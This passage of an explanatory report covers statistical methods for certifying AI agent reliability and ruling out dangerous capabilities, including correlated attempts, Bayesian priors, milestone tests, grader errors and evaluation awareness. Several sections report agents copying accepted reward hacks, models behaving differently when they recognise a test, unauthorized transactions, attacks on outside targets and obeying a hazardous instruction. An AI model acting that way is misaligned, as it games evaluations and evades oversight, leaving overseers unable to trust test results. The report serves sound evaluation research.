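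Correlation between attempts can make a zero-failure test much too easy to pass. If all 29 attempts in the 29-attempt test share one session and their correlation is 0.2, the beta formula gives an agent with a 90% success rate a 40% chance of passing, compared with 4.7% if the attempts were independent. Adding attempts to the same session hardly helps, since it would take about 5,900 successes in a row to reduce the false-pass risk to 5%. One attempt in each of 29 separate sessions would be enough.

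The betting test doesn't solve the problem, because the agent's chance of success rises above the unacceptable rate in a good session.

For estimating an average, n attempts in one session are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty attempts are worth 4.2, and no number of attempts is worth more than five. The same formula covers repeated attempts at different tasks, where the shared condition is the difficulty of the task. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulated suite, the correlation between attempts at the same task is one third, so the 400 attempts are worth about 55.

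### What attempts can share

One attempt can leave behind changes that help or hinder the next. Li and colleagues warn that pass@k becomes unreliable if attempts share database rows, cached tool results or other side effects. Thinkingbox therefore gives every attempt its own isolated session.

Attempts that use the same outside service can fail together. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents with deliberate faults, including time-outs, incomplete data and rate limits (caps on how many requests a service accepts). Rate limits lowered success the most. Running many attempts in parallel can trigger such a limit, so the test setup may itself make the attempts dependent.

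Repeated attempts at a task also share the wording of the prompt. When Gupta reworded the tasks and added distracting details and corrections, the success rate of agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. Repeating one wording measures the agent's success rate with that wording, which may differ from its rate with others.

Reusing a random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices, can also make attempts too similar. If everything else is deterministic, twenty attempts with the same seed will be identical. In practice, small calculation differences usually make them diverge, but often later than with ordinary random sampling. For DeepSWE-preview, Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts typically diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0.

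Shared memory can have much larger effects. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of them cheated. When it showed a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. The agents then got a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A tester who wants independent attempts therefore has to clear the agent's own memory as well as the shared files.

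Finally, a company that provides a model over the internet can update it during a test. Attempts before and after the update then measure two different agents, and the combined success rate may not be accurate for either one.

### Detecting and preventing dependence

The tester can look for dependence by recording the session, time, server, model version and prompt for each attempt, then comparing success rates between groups. Suppose there are ten sessions of 20 attempts and the agent averages 90%. If the attempts are independent, the session averages should have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. If attempts in the same session have a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 14.7 points. The tester can check whether the observed spread could be due to chance by shuffling the results among the sessions thousands of times and counting how often the shuffled spread is at least as large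 as the observed one.

The six runs of *SWE-agent* allow a similar check. If the runs were independent, their scores should have had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, judging by how often two attempts at the same task gave different results. The actual standard deviation was 0.5. Independent runs would agree that closely about 2% of the time, so this may be luck. There is no sign of a fault that affected all the tasks in some runs, which would have made the scores vary more than expected.

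If every attempt succeeds, all the sessions look the same and these checks cannot detect dependence. Passing a zero-failure test is therefore no evidence that the attempts were independent, and the tester has to rely on the design of the test for independence.

A tester can repeat some attempts with simulated tools to find out whether the model or its environment causes the variation. Yagubyan used ten tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs had to come from the model. If success rates vary between sessions with the live tools but not with the simulated ones, the live tools are the likely cause.

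To prevent dependence, a tester can:

- start every attempt from a clean copy of the environment, with empty caches, no memory of earlier attempts and a new seed
- use several wordings of each task, if the claim is meant to cover more than one
- fix the model version, and repeat a few cheap reference tasks throughout the test to detect unannounced changes
- spread the attempts over many sessions, and alternate between agents within each session when comparing them

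If attempts within a session may still be related, the safest approach is to count sessions instead of attempts. If the sessions are independent, 59 of them without a failure are enough to certify an average success rate of at least 95%, however strongly the attempts within each session are correlated. Running 20 attempts in each session instead of one would not raise the rate that this method certifies, so one attempt per session is enough.

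## Saving attempts with earlier results and stage-by-stage progress

The tests described so far use no earlier results, and each attempt covers the whole task. Testers often have results from the agent's previous version or can start an attempt halfway through the task. Either can reduce the number of full attempts needed, but only under assumptions that the attempts themselves don't test.

### Earlier results as a beta prior

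Bayesian statistics treats the success rate p as uncertain and describes it with a probability distribution, called the prior before the test and the posterior after it. The usual choice for a success rate is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

After s successes and f failures, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + s, b + f) posterior. The prior therefore has the same effect as attempts that the agent has already made.

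Setting a and b to 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n attempts without a failure, the posterior probability that p exceeds 95% is 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹. This reaches 95% at n = 58, one fewer than in the classical zero-failure test. The Jeffreys prior, another common "neutral" prior, sets a and b to 0.5 and needs only 38 attempts without a failure, about a third fewer than the uniform prior.

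Suppose the agent's previous version succeeded in all 40 attempts. A tester who counts them in full starts with a = 41 and b = 1, so the new version needs only 18 straight successes to pass. But if the update has lowered the success rate to 90%, the new version still passes 15% of the time, compared with 0.2% under the 58-attempt test. If the rate is exactly 95%, it passes 40% of the time.

The tester can discount the old results by counting each old attempt as a quarter of a new one, which raises the requirement to 48 clean attempts. If the tester instead assigns an 80% chance that the old record applies in full and a 20% chance that it is worthless, the new version needs only 20 clean attempts, two more than with no discount. Clean attempts are what the old record predicted, so a short run of them removes most of the doubt.

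### The two risks in Bayesian form

The false-pass risk is calculated for an agent with one chosen success rate, but a regulator may care more about what fraction of passing agents are bad. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) describes both measures. The posterior consumer's risk is the probability that p is at or below the unacceptable rate, given that the agent passed. The posterior producer's risk is the probability that p is at or above the acceptable rate, given that the agent failed.

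The share of passing agents that are unreliable and the share of failing agents that are reliable both depend on which agents developers submit. Suppose half of them succeed 99% of the time and half 95%, and all take the 59-attempt zero-failure test. About 8% of those that pass are 95% agents, and 32% of those that fail are 99% agents. If only one submission in ten is a 99% agent, 44% of those that pass are 95% agents, although the test and its 5% false-pass risk are the same.

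A third version averages the false-pass risk over all unacceptable success rates, weighted by the prior. This can make a weak test look strong. With a uniform prior, requiring 11 successes in 11 attempts keeps the average risk below 5%, because most of the rates being averaged are far below 95%. But an agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% would pass that test 57% of the time.

### Assurance

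A developer planning a test also wants to know how likely the agent is to pass. The usual calculation assumes a success rate, such as 99%. Assurance, an idea from clinical trials, instead averages the probability of passing over everything the developer considers plausible:

assurance = ∫ P(pass | p) · prior(p) dp

Suppose a developer's prior has a = 99 and b = 1, which gives a mean of 99% but allows for somewhat worse agents. The assurance is 63% for the 59-attempt zero-failure test and 89% for the (181, 4) plan, which allows four failures in 181 attempts. An agent at exactly 99% would pass the (181, 4) plan 96% of the time, so the developer's uncertainty about p roughly triples the chance of failing, from 4% to 11%.

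Wilson and Farrow recommend separate priors for designing the test and for judging its result. The developer pays for a failed test, so the developer's beliefs can determine the size of the test. The verdict should come from a classical rule or from a prior that the people relying on the agent would accept. This could be a sceptical prior, which gives the agent only a small chance, say 5%, of meeting the target. The uniform prior gives exactly that chance for a 95% target. An overconfident developer then wastes money on a test that the agent is likely to fail, but doesn't make the test easier to pass.

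### Bayesian stopping

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a free software package from AISI that ends an evaluation early. It tracks a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated posterior probability, and stops when the interval is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking. It applies this rule to individual test questions and to whole groups of them.

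Pilditch tried it in nine settings that combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each evaluation asked about 200 questions ten times each. The models completed all of the roughly 2,000 trials, and the software recorded where it would have stopped, using 97% intervals and a target width of five percentage points. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, averaging 81%. For right-or-wrong scores, the kind that pass rules use, the saving was 59% to 84%. Scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and never by more than 2.2.

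The method controls the width of the interval but doesn't control the rate of wrong verdicts. In a simulation of right-or-wrong scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The risk is particularly high when successes are rare, because an agent that has failed every attempt so far can produce a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated score is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is. None of the nine settings had a score that low, but Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

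As many Bayesians argue, a posterior is valid regardless of the rule used to stop the test, because it depends only on the prior and the data. But checking the posterior after every attempt raises the risk of a false pass about as much as checking a classical bound does. With a uniform prior and a required posterior probability of 95%, that risk reaches 11% by attempt 152. A tester who needs a guaranteed limit on the risk therefore still needs an anytime-valid test.

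### Assuming only part of a prior

A beta prior assigns a probability to every range of success rates, and few testers could defend all of those numbers. With conservative Bayesian inference, developed for systems such as nuclear protection software, the tester states only what the evidence supports, for example 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the method considers every prior that fits this statement and reports the result least favorable to the reliability claim.

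Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the worst prior. For a clean record, it puts all the favorable belief at the highest failure rate the tester considered good, and the rest just above the limit that the test must certify. If θ is the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and q is the limit, the posterior confidence after n clean attempts is at least

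θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

With ε = 1% and q = 5%, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Prior confidence that the agent fails at most 1% of the time | Clean attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 125 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 90% | 19 |

The classical test needs 59 attempts. A conservative analysis can need fewer or more, depending on what the tester can justify beforehand. The conservative analysis can never certify a failure rate below ε, however long the test, because the tester claimed nothing about lower rates.

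With 80% prior confidence, a single failure raises the number of required attempts from 38 to 110, even if the tester also assumes that no agent fails less than 0.1% of the time. The worst prior after a failure is one in which good agents almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that this agent is not one of them.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. A RAND Corporation study had calculated that 275 million miles without a death would show, at 95% confidence, that a car is as safe as human drivers. The conservative method requires 69 million miles if prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

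They also considered a new version that is probably no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the tester is certain that the new one is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the tester is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the strong prior confidence applied only to the old version and "probably no worse" is a weaker starting point. A very long clean record for the old version can even raise the requirement, because such a record makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally safe and the new one isn't.

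*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a more favorable example, in which the assessor also has 80% prior confidence in the car's safety under the new conditions. The same car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work. Counting old attempts one for one is therefore hard to defend when a developer has retrained an agent's model.

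*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that the more of the prior a tester can specify, the closer the conservative answer comes to the ordinary Bayesian one.

### Splitting a task at a checkpoint

A long task gives the tester another way to save. Suppose an agent must break into a network and then take over its main server. If p₁ is its success rate at the break-in and p₂ its success rate at the takeover once it is inside, then

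p = p₁ · p₂

The tester can save a copy of the network just after the intruder gets in and start separate attempts from there. Showing that each stage's rate is at most 10% is enough to support a rule-out claim that p is at most 1%.

Either bound could be wrong, so the tester must split the 5% error risk between the two stages. With 2.5% each, each stage needs 36 attempts without a success, for a total of 72 shorter attempts, compared with 299 full attempts for testing the whole task. The tester can also split the risk unevenly, for instance with 4% for the stage that costs more to run (31 attempts) and 1% for the other (44 attempts).

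The tester needs even fewer attempts if they decide in advance to accept only a record with no success at either stage. For an agent with p above 1%, the probability of such a record is the product of the probabilities of seeing no success at each stage. That product is largest when both success rates are 10%, and with 15 attempts per stage it is then 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. Thirty stage attempts can therefore replace 299 full ones. If some attempts succeed, the tester has to go back to separate bounds. With 12 successes in 30 at the first stage and none in 30 at the second, the bounds are 59% and 12%, and their product is about 7%.

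Splitting a task into two stages doesn't reduce the testing needed to support a reliability claim. To show that p is at least 95%, the tester needs every attempt at both stages to succeed. If the stages have success rates p₁ and p₂, an agent succeeds in all n attempts at each stage with probability p₁ⁿ · p₂ⁿ, which equals pⁿ. The test therefore still takes 59 attempts at each stage, the same work as 59 full attempts.

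### When the product is wrong

The formula holds only if p₂ is the success rate from the states the agent actually reaches. An agent that broke in by itself may have collected passwords that the tester's prepared copy lacks, so the product of the measured rates can be too low. The product can also be too high, because the agent may have set off an alarm.

Testers can solve this problem by starting the second stage from saved copies of the agent's own successful break-ins, provided they draw the copies at random and have enough of them. Twenty attempts from one saved copy all share whatever was unusual about it. Testers most want to split the task when the agent never completes the first stage, but then there are no copies to use.

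A hidden common cause can make the formula wrong even if the prepared states are realistic. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an unseen condition decides whether all attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail. If the condition is favorable 10% of the time, separate tests measure a 10% success rate at both stages. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but the agent completes the whole task 10% of the time.

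They also cite work by Bishop and Povyakalo on systems that fail only if every component fails. If the components may depend on one another in any way, testing them separately provides no more evidence than testing the whole system the same total number of times. In the network example, the thirty clean stage attempts would then support a limit of only about 10%, not 1%.

### Milestone estimates against measured rates

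Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind brought this approach to dangerous-capability tests in 2024. They divided tasks into milestones, started the agent at each one and multiplied the success rates. When the agent was stuck, they used a second method, expert best-of-N. The model proposed several next steps, ranked by the probability it gave each one, and a human expert picked the first useful step. The further down the list that step was, the more it lowered the estimated success rate.

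Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked both methods on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times, beginning later milestones from the agent's own successful runs. These are five of the tasks:

| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of that estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
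|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Analyzing food sales | 95% | 77% | 84% | 5.5% |
| Calculating freon volumes | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The milestone estimate was below the measured rate on all ten tasks, and on seven the measured rate was outside the estimate's interval. The estimates were too low mainly because they required agents to pass every milestone in order, and agents often reached the right answer by another route. When Højmark and colleagues counted a full run as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, nine of the ten measured rates were inside the intervals. The script task is the closest to a real rule-out test because success was rare, and its estimate was thirty times too low. Three successes in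 100 runs give only a rough measurement, but even the lower end of the exact 95% interval, 0.6%, is above the estimate's upper limit.

Expert best-of-N did much worse because its formula multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)) whenever the expert picks the ith proposal. Picking the first proposal therefore halves the estimate, even when the step is easy. On the eight-step doubling task, eight halvings reduced the estimate to 0.4%, although the model completed the task 96% of the time.

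Both methods tended to underestimate the agents' capabilities, which is the dangerous direction for a rule-out claim. Højmark and colleagues prove that milestones give steadier estimates from the same number of samples. When two stages each have a 10% success rate, the variance is about a fifth of that from full runs. But if the milestones estimate the wrong quantity, they can mislead a tester more than the noisier estimates from full runs would.

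### Failures at every stage and repeated attempts

A real attacker can try many times, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what a "clean sheet", a record with no success at any milestone, shows about a whole campaign. The answer depends on how much progress a failure erases. Let p be the success rate at each of k milestones, and let the agent make B attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one. When success is rare, its chance of finishing is approximately

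B · pᵏ if every failure sends it back to the start, and

(B · p)ᵏ / k! if it keeps every milestone it has passed.

They apply this to a published DeepMind result in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". At 97.5% confidence, the joint calculation from the network example puts the chance of completing one full run below about 1 in 16,600. Forty full runs without a success would have shown only that the chance was below 8.8%.

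For a campaign, the limit that the same forty failures support depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the records show that its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 milestone attempts. (A simpler formula, which doesn't need a computer search, gives 169.) If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts. The records can't rule out a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, and at that rate an agent that keeps its progress would finish within 100 attempts 98% of the time, compared with less than 0.6% for an agent that has to start over.

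The reset rule also determines how the amount of testing required grows with the attacker's budget. For a four-milestone task with a small permitted risk, a budget 10,000 times larger requires about 10 times as many clean stage attempts if every failure erases all progress, 100 times as many if the agent can save its progress halfway, and 10,000 times as many if it saves after every milestone. For a budget of a million attempts and a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000, the test requires about 1,200 stage attempts with full resets and 16 million if the agent saves after every milestone.

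Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show how to allocate those attempts. A short section between two checkpoints gives little protection against an attacker with a large budget, who will almost certainly get through it eventually. As the permitted risk becomes very small, the most efficient test puts nearly all its attempts on the sections that this attacker would still rarely complete, and divides them equally among those sections' milestones.

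Their bounds allow the agent to adapt and to remember earlier attempts, but only if its chance of passing a milestone never rises above the rate in the test, whatever happened before. They call this the transport assumption and stress that the test doesn't check it. An agent can violate it by learning from its failures or by reaching a milestone in a better position than the tester prepared. The bounds also require that no route skips a milestone, but the agents in the 2024 experiments often found such a route.

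## Grading errors and differences between test and use

All the bounds so far assume that the recorded results are correct and that the test resembles real use. A tester can measure grading errors and correct for them, and a rule written in advance prevents most of the problems caused by crashed attempts. Differences between the test and real use are harder to correct for, especially if the model can tell the two apart.

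### A grader's two error rates

Many testers have a second language model grade the attempts, because human experts are slow and expensive. Such a grader can miss failures, and it can also fail good attempts. Let q be the agent's true failure rate, m the share of failures that the grader misses, and w the share of successes that it wrongly fails. Then

observed failure rate = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)w

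and solving for q gives

q = (observed failure rate − w) / (1 − m − w)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

With a perfect grader, 299 attempts without a failure put q below 1%. If the grader misses one failure in five, the upper limit on q rises to 1.25%, and it takes 373 attempts with no recorded failure to bring it back to 1%. If the grader catches only one failure in five, the limit after 299 such attempts is 5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on model graders for agents that handle transactions, argues for using a measured miss rate to correct the reported quality, rather than just reporting the two together.

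Wrongly failed attempts make a clean record hard to achieve, but they don't weaken the evidence it provides. If the grader fails 1% of good attempts, even a perfect agent fails the 299-attempt test about 95% of the time. The tester can have a person recheck every recorded failure, which would be about three of the 299 attempts for a perfect agent. The plan has to include this step from the start. A reviewer who excuses real failures raises m.

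For a rule-out claim, the dangerous grading error is a missed success. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web-agent runs graded by both experts and three models. The models recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. If a grader recognizes 18% of successes, 59 attempts with no recorded success put p below 27% instead of 5%. The analysis doesn't show that length alone caused the drop, but dangerous tasks are often long.

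Whether a grader more often fails successful runs or passes failed ones can depend on its underlying model. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tried five grading methods with each of two models and examined the runs that at least four methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 runs were successes graded as failures, while with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures graded as successes. A majority vote among the five methods would also have misgraded all of these runs.

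### Auditing a sample of grades

To estimate m and w, people grade some of the attempts that the model has also graded. The estimates are uncertain, and the pass rule has to allow for that. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, first convert the highest tolerable failure rate, L, into the rate that the grader would record:

L′ = L(1 − m) + (1 − L)w

The agent passes if its observed failure rate is below

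L′ − 1.645 · √[ L′(1 − L′)/n + L²m(1 − m)/n_f + (1 − L)²w(1 − w)/n_s ]

where n is the number of attempts that the model graded, and n_f and n_s are the numbers of failures and successes in the human audit.

Suppose L is 5%, and the audit of 100 failures and 100 successes gives estimates of 20% for m and 1% for w. With 1,000 model-graded attempts, the agent passes if the grader records failures in fewer than 3.0% of them. Unlimited attempts would raise that threshold only to 3.4%, because the uncertainty about the grader would remain. Auditing 1,000 successes instead of 100 would raise it to 3.7%.

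The formula uses the bell-curve approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may be imprecise when failures are rare. For a clean record, the tester can instead use exact bounds and split the 5% error risk between the grader and the agent. Suppose the grader caught 80 of 100 known failures. Allotting one percentage point of the risk to the grader gives a lower bound of 69% on the share of failures it catches. With the other four points, 299 clean attempts put the observed failure rate below 1.07%. The true rate is therefore below 1.07% / 0.69, or 1.55%.

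It may be better to have people grade the agent's attempts directly. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected model grader gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human grades, even if model grading is free and unlimited. If the grader is equally accurate on successes and failures, it needs about 96% accuracy for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, and 99% for one that succeeds 99% of the time. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. When a test consists of 59 attempts that cost $168 each, human grading may add little to the total cost.

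Error rates measured on one agent may also be wrong for another. Good agents produce few failures, so a tester will be tempted to measure m on weaker agents, whose failures may be easier to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that sharing one set of error rates across models needs justification and can't be the default.

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people audit a random sample of the tested agent's attempts. Each attempt has a known probability of being checked, and each correction is weighted by the inverse of that probability. Suppose people check each of 300 attempts with probability 20% and find one failure that the grader missed. That failure counts as five failures, which raises the estimated failure rate by 1.7 percentage points. The estimate is correct on average whatever errors the grader makes, as long as the human checks are correct.

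Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents and found that correcting every agent with the same two error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions. Random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points. They also build a betting test on the audited results, which lets the tester stop at any time, but its guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't change and the tasks are drawn independently.

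Human grades can also contain errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that m and w then measure agreement with the human graders rather than with the truth.

Some errors come from faults in the task itself, so repeating the task does not remove them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

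Even correct grades measure only what the grading rules count as success. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) describes a task in which an agent chooses a restaurant from conflicting records. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed, mostly because the others did not name all the required source files. The success rate is therefore 98% for a user who needs only the right restaurant and 26% for one who needs to check the reasoning.

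### Attempts that crash

A server can fail or a connection can drop before an attempt has a result. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filtered out roughly 27% of trials on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench because of infrastructure errors.

Dropping crashed attempts is harmless only if crashes are equally likely to remove successes and failures. If a tester drops a share a of the attempts that would have succeeded and a share b of those that would have failed, the measured success rate is

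p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, half of its failures are time-outs, and the tester reruns every time-out. The measured rate rises to 94.7%, and the agent's chance of passing the 59-attempt zero-failure test rises from 0.2% to 4.1%. For a rule-out claim, outages can make the measured rate too low, because long, successful attacks are more exposed to them. If the true success rate p is 10% and outages remove half of the successes but no failures, the tester measures 5.3%.

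Benchmarks differ on what to rerun. *HippoCamp* (2026), which tests agents on personal computers, reruns time-outs, empty answers and outputs it can't parse. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer infrastructure, reruns only failures that occur before the agent starts. After that, every attempt counts, so an agent can't get a rerun by breaking its own environment. *InfraBench*'s stricter rule suits a reliability claim better, because users would also experience the time-outs and empty answers.

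The cause of a crash isn't always obvious. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), agents run companies in a simulated supply chain, and the software at first treated a failed call to the model as an order for zero goods. GPT-6 Luna's calls failed because of a limit of 20 requests per minute, which is the tester's responsibility. Seven later failures by a DeepSeek model looked similar, but they should count against the agent because the model had used its entire 12,000-token allowance on hidden reasoning without writing an answer.

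A tester who decides such cases after seeing the results will tend to look for excuses only when an attempt has failed, so successful attempts with the same faults stay in the record. This bias may arise even when the tester believes every excuse. If an agent at the unacceptable rate of 95% takes the 59-attempt test and the tester finds a reason to rerun one failure in three, the false-pass risk rises from 5% to 13%.

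Before the test, the tester therefore has to write down which errors trigger a rerun, how many reruns each attempt can have, and what happens if they all crash. The triggers should come from server logs and apply to successes as well as failures. Some cases are easy to overlook. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) adopted its rerun rule only after counting 30 connection errors as failures, and extended the rule when an outage of the robot's vision service caused more. The paper lists these incidents, so readers can judge the changes.

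If some attempts never get a result, it is safest to count them against the claim, as failures for a reliability claim and as successes for a rule-out claim. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scored 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments, so the missing runs could change the overall rate by at most about half a point. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two models because of infrastructure trouble, which leaves a 4.6-point range of possible scores on the full set. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) recalculated its results under two other rules for excluding errors by its simulated user, and no agent's rate moved by more than two points.

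### Different tasks, tools and settings

A certificate covers the set-up that the tester used. If real use differs only in its mix of tasks, and the tester knows that mix, they can correct the average by weighting the results for each type of task to match it. Changes to the agent's surroundings usually require a new test.

Koc and colleagues ran 18 models in each of five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes actions). GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in one harness and 55.4% in another. Among the five best models, the typical gap between harnesses (9.6 points) was larger than the typical gap between models (7.9 points).

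Instructions can change results even more. In OpenAI's tests in realistic workplace software, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorized transactions in 38.0% of cases, but in 7.4% when it had a policy on when to ask the user for approval. AISI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises with apparent internet access and recorded attacks on outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500.

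Running more attempts does not correct for any of these differences and only gives a more precise success rate for the wrong set-up. The tester has to use the tools, instructions and reasoning effort that users will have, name them in the certificate, and test again when the developer updates the model.

### Models that recognize a test

A test that closely copies the real set-up can still mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can bias results in either direction. The model may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it has noticed that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

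Suppose a model recognizes a share r of test attempts as tests and never fails in those, but fails at rate q in the rest and in real use. Its failure rate in the test is (1 − r)q. If r is 50%, 299 clean attempts show only that q is below 2%, instead of below 1%. If r is 100%, even a million clean attempts would set no upper bound on q. Testers can't simply correct for r, because they see only the suspicions that a model writes down in its reasoning.

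For GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools. The model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra in 34 tasks (0.063%), 53% fewer than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact upper confidence bound on GPT-6 Astra's rate is 0.084%. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced suspicion of a test, the reduction was still about 57%. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced suspicion still could.

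Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. The model expressed awareness that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and 50.6% at "max". In one part of the study, where the model was told what harm inaccurate data would cause, it falsified no data labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below 0.015% under those conditions. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because of the model's test awareness and the short testing period.

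OpenAI is similarly cautious about its own clean results, writing in the card that seeing no failures "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings". GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted targets in OpenAI's test of difficult hacking tasks, but the test had only two kinds of target, and OpenAI calls the result limited evidence about other tasks. OpenAI also says that testers can treat evaluations in which a model reasons about its grading much like those it saw in training.

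Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *SayDo* (2026), which gives models control of simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But in one episode, a model that suspected a test considered refusing a hazardous instruction, concluded that the testers probably wanted it carried out, and obeyed. AISI's hacking exercises raise a similar concern. GPT-6 Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks outsiders only when the environment really is simulated, the 60 attacks overstate the real danger. AISI is running further experiments to check this.

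The best available remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use and to check whether this has worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often its model mentions a test during evaluations and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except on the jailbreak tests. This suggests that the other tests contain few obvious clues, but the comparison can't detect a model that notices a test without mentioning it.

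### Whether to report the bound anyway

Kaur argues that a bound is still worth reporting. In Kaur's view, evidence of safety needs a large enough sample, test inputs that represent real use, and good behavior that extends beyond the particular test. A statistical bound covers only the sample size, but a developer can use it before the test to work out which claims the results could support. Kaur compares this to medicine, where early failures led to requirements for larger, planned trials, not to the conclusion that trials were useless.

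Kaur also concedes that a model's awareness of being tested can limit what repeated attempts can show. If a model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, all its results reflect that one choice, and more attempts don't keep adding evidence.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who derive statistical bounds of this kind themselves, say the main risk is that people will misuse them as unconditional safety claims. Feng and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on statistical certificates when the stakes are high. Apollo's objection applies even to readers who understand the conditions on a bound. If a model often suspects it is being tested, a low failure rate may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

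The case for reporting the bound is strongest when the bound is weak. Ten attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, even with perfect grading and a realistic test, and printing that bound makes clear that they can't support a claim of 1%. A bound as low as 0.015% needs to be printed with the conditions it depends on. At that point chance is no longer the main source of doubt, and the money for another 20,000 runs would be better spent on more realistic tests or on monitoring the agent in use.

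## Three complete test designs and their costs

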